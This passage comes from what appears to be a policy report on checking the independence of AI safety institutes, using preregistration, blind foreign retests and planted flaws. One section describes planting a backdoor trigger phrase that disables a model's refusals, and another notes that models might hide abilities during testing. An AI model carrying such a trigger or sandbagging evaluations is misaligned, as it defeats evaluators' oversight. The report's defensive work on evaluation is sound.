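- Each model has a 30 per cent chance of having a serious fault that the testers find.
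- Security rules and agreements with companies allow the body to publish one result in ten, whatever the result is.

For a candid body, the chance that any one model leads to published criticism is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The chance of a whole year without published criticism is therefore 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.737. For a timid body it is 1. After a silent year, Bayes' rule, which is the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives the probability that the body is candid:

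(0.5 × 0.737) / (0.5 × 0.737 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.42

A year of silence lowers the observer's estimate of the probability that the body is candid only from 50 per cent to 42 per cent. If the body had been free to publish everything, a candid one would have had a 2.8 per cent chance of staying silent (0.7¹⁰), and the estimate would have fallen to about 3 per cent. Silence is therefore strong evidence against candour only when a body is free to publish.

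In practice, timid bodies probably publish some criticism, which makes silence even less informative. If the timid body published a third as many criticisms as the candid one, the answer would be about 45 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the secrecy rules are neutral. If officials wrote them to spare certain companies, political interference would have caused the silence, even though the testers were candid. An observer who saw only the silence could not tell whether the rules were neutral or written to spare those companies. She also could not conclude that the models were safe, because she would never have heard about most of the faults the testers found.

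### Registering every evaluation in advance

If safety bodies had to list every evaluation in a public register before testing began, outsiders could count how many went unpublished. Each entry would give the date, the dangers to be studied, the planned tests, the result that would count as serious, and a deadline for publishing the findings or explaining a delay. Researchers call this preregistration, and medical journals expect it for drug trials, partly because drug companies used to leave disappointing trials unpublished.

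*Safety Under Scaffolding* describes preregistration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety testing, and Reuel and colleagues found no link to a registered plan in their records of 635 benchmarks. Reporting standards have begun to cover preregistration. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which applies to tests of chemical and biological risks, requires a report on a model to state which results would have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, the report must also state whether this interpretation was registered beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

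UK AISI could start quickly because it already does much of the work in private. The institute wrote in 2024 that before it receives a model, its staff document and approve the experiments and a draft report, including the kind of headline claims they expect to make. It calls this preregistration too. However, outsiders cannot see the plans, so the process mainly helps the institute's own staff work quickly and carefully.

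The institute leaves its final prompts and settings open, since nobody knows which ones will work until the model arrives. Kalkar and colleagues sensibly suggest that evaluators record and justify any change to the test plan, and that their reports separate the results of planned tests from exploratory findings.

UK AISI could address confidentiality concerns by using code names in the register until the model is public. It already gives one to each main AI company and each pre-deployment test. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of each plan, a short string of characters calculated from the file. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but anyone who later receives the plan can use it to check that nobody has changed the plan.

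An independent body should publish equally sensitive findings at about the same rate whichever company they concern, and it should have good reasons for any delay. A body that isn't independent is likely to withhold damaging findings about favoured companies more often or for longer. Security is the main confounder, since an honest body would also keep its most dangerous findings secret. An inspector with a security clearance would therefore have to compare equally sensitive unpublished reports.

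A body could cheat by testing a model informally and opening an entry only if it liked the results. Developers' records of when they gave testers access would expose this if the developers released them, but a company that had escaped criticism would not be eager to do so.

### Blind retests by another country

Repeating some evaluations in another country could reveal national bias. An outside organiser would choose, say, one evaluation in five at random. Another country's institute would test the same version of the model with the same amount of time and computing power, without seeing the first result. The selection has to be random because a body that could choose which of its results were checked would send its best work.

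Some institutes may be stricter than others overall, so researchers should compare how each one treats domestic and foreign models. In an invented example, CAISI rates the danger of a group of American models at 3 out of 10 and a group of Chinese models at 7, while Japan's institute rates the same groups at 5 and 7. CAISI does not seem to be lenient in general, because the two institutes agree about the Chinese models, but it rates the American ones two points lower than Japan's institute does. If neither institute had a national bias, the gap between the two groups should be about the same in both sets of ratings.

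Choosing the second institute is the hard part. An ally may also have reasons to go easy on American companies, especially if it depends on them for access and investment. Its testers may use the same exercises and make the same mistakes. A less experienced team might also miss faults in a model it had rarely used. Retests by two or three countries with different interests would help, because they are less likely to share a bias.

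The institutes could arrange this through an existing network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* says the network's coordinating role is increasingly nominal because the United States had withdrawn from joint testing. That may be too pessimistic, given the joint British and American report on Kimi K3, but neither institute's work on that report was a blind check on the other's.

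A retest also requires the first institute to describe its method in enough detail for others to repeat it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators disclose this much where feasible. Institutes could share the sensitive details with one another without publishing them.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body should review a mix of private evaluators' cases: some chosen at random, some with serious consequences and some that drew credible complaints. To test independence, researchers should calculate error rates for the random cases separately, because cases that drew complaints will contain more mistakes than usual, even if the evaluator is honest.

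### Models with planted flaws

When a public body fails to warn of a danger, its staff may have been unable to find it or unwilling to report it. Planted flaws can help show which. An outside organiser would train a model with a known fault, such as a secret phrase that switches off its refusals, and seal a description of the fault. The testers would then receive the model as part of their ordinary work. Forensic laboratories use proficiency tests to check their staff, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest including similar tests in AI evaluators' routine work where feasible.

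Afterwards the organiser would compare the sealed description with the testers' logs and their report. Suppose ten flaws were planted and the report includes four. If the logs also include only four, the team lacked the skill, time or access to find the rest, which doesn't show a lack of independence. If the logs include nine, somebody left five known flaws out of the report, and an independent body should report every flaw it finds.

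The organiser could look for favouritism by giving the same flawed model to several teams under different company names, assigned at random. Since the model is identical, a consistent difference between the teams' reports would have to come from the name. This test avoids the differences in access and skill that affect comparisons between companies and governments. But it may be hard to carry out, because experienced testers might recognise a company's model from its writing style.

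A fair test needs flaws that a willing team could find. If a flaw appears at random in one request out of a hundred, a team that tries 50 requests has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing it, while a team that tries 300 has a 95 per cent chance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that evaluators register in advance the rate of harmful behaviour their tests should be able to detect. With that figure, the organiser could avoid blaming a team for missing a flaw its method was unlikely to reveal.

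The main confounder is that planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. A secret phrase is a simple fault with a definite cause, while a real model may behave badly only in a long task that nobody thought to try. Models might also hide abilities during a test, so *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that even compulsory testing might not be sufficient. A team could do well on planted phrases and still miss these hidden abilities.

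The organiser would have to reveal that the flaw was planted before officials warned the public, or a real company, about an invented danger. The test could therefore show whether testers reported the flaw in their draft, but not whether a minister would have allowed them to publish it. Political pressure may well be strongest at the publication stage, so planted flaws would work best alongside a public register.

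### Which tests could start now

Outsiders can already do a limited version of most of these tests. The table puts the easiest first.

| Test | Possible now from public records or open models | What the full test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Almost all of it | Publication of the testing agreements |
| Before-and-after study | A small one, using published reports | Dates and severity of unpublished reports |
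| Paired comparison | A small one, using reports by companies and governments | The same model version and equal access for every team |
| Advance register | A rough count of missing reports, where a body gives its total | The testing body's consent, and developers' access records |
| Foreign retests | Retests of open models | Consent from the developer and both governments for closed models |
| Career records | A count of moves, using public CVs | Confidential records of who judged what |
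| Planted flaws | A trial with volunteers and an altered open model | Consent from the testing body's managers, and secrecy from its testers |

Retesting open models is probably the best available check that needs nobody's approval. Any institute can download the DeepSeek models that CAISI assessed, along with OpenAI's gpt-oss, and repeat the comparison between Chinese and American models. It would not have CAISI's private questions, but using its own would make the check more independent. The main weakness is that the most capable American models are closed, and those are the models for which a national conflict of interest matters most.

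Tests that use public records also depend on what governments will release. The Trump administration withheld its testing framework from Protect Democracy despite reaching an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Researchers who wanted dates and severity ratings for unpublished reports could expect similar resistance.

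UK AISI could set up a register without a new law and without naming any unreleased models. CAISI could too, if its superiors agreed. A refusal would not prove bias, since a public body's lawyers might worry about its agreements with companies. But a register would cost little compared with testing a model, so a body that refused should give a specific reason. Starting a register early would also improve the other tests, because researchers could pick retests at random from a complete list and the before-and-after studies would no longer omit unpublished reports.

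A test needs the force of law when someone who could lose from it can refuse to take part. A developer has little reason to volunteer for a comparison that might show its team was too lenient, and the White House has already asked companies to keep new models from British testers. Parliament or Congress could require equal access for a second evaluator, protect a body's right to publish, and let an inspector see everything that stayed secret. Researchers would also need legal authority to link confidential career and shareholding records to individual test results, with safeguards for the testers' privacy.

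The EU could go furthest under existing law. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts, so it could give the same model to two groups who did not know each other's results. Because of the article's conditions, the models tested would not be a random sample, but the developer would have no say in who tested them.
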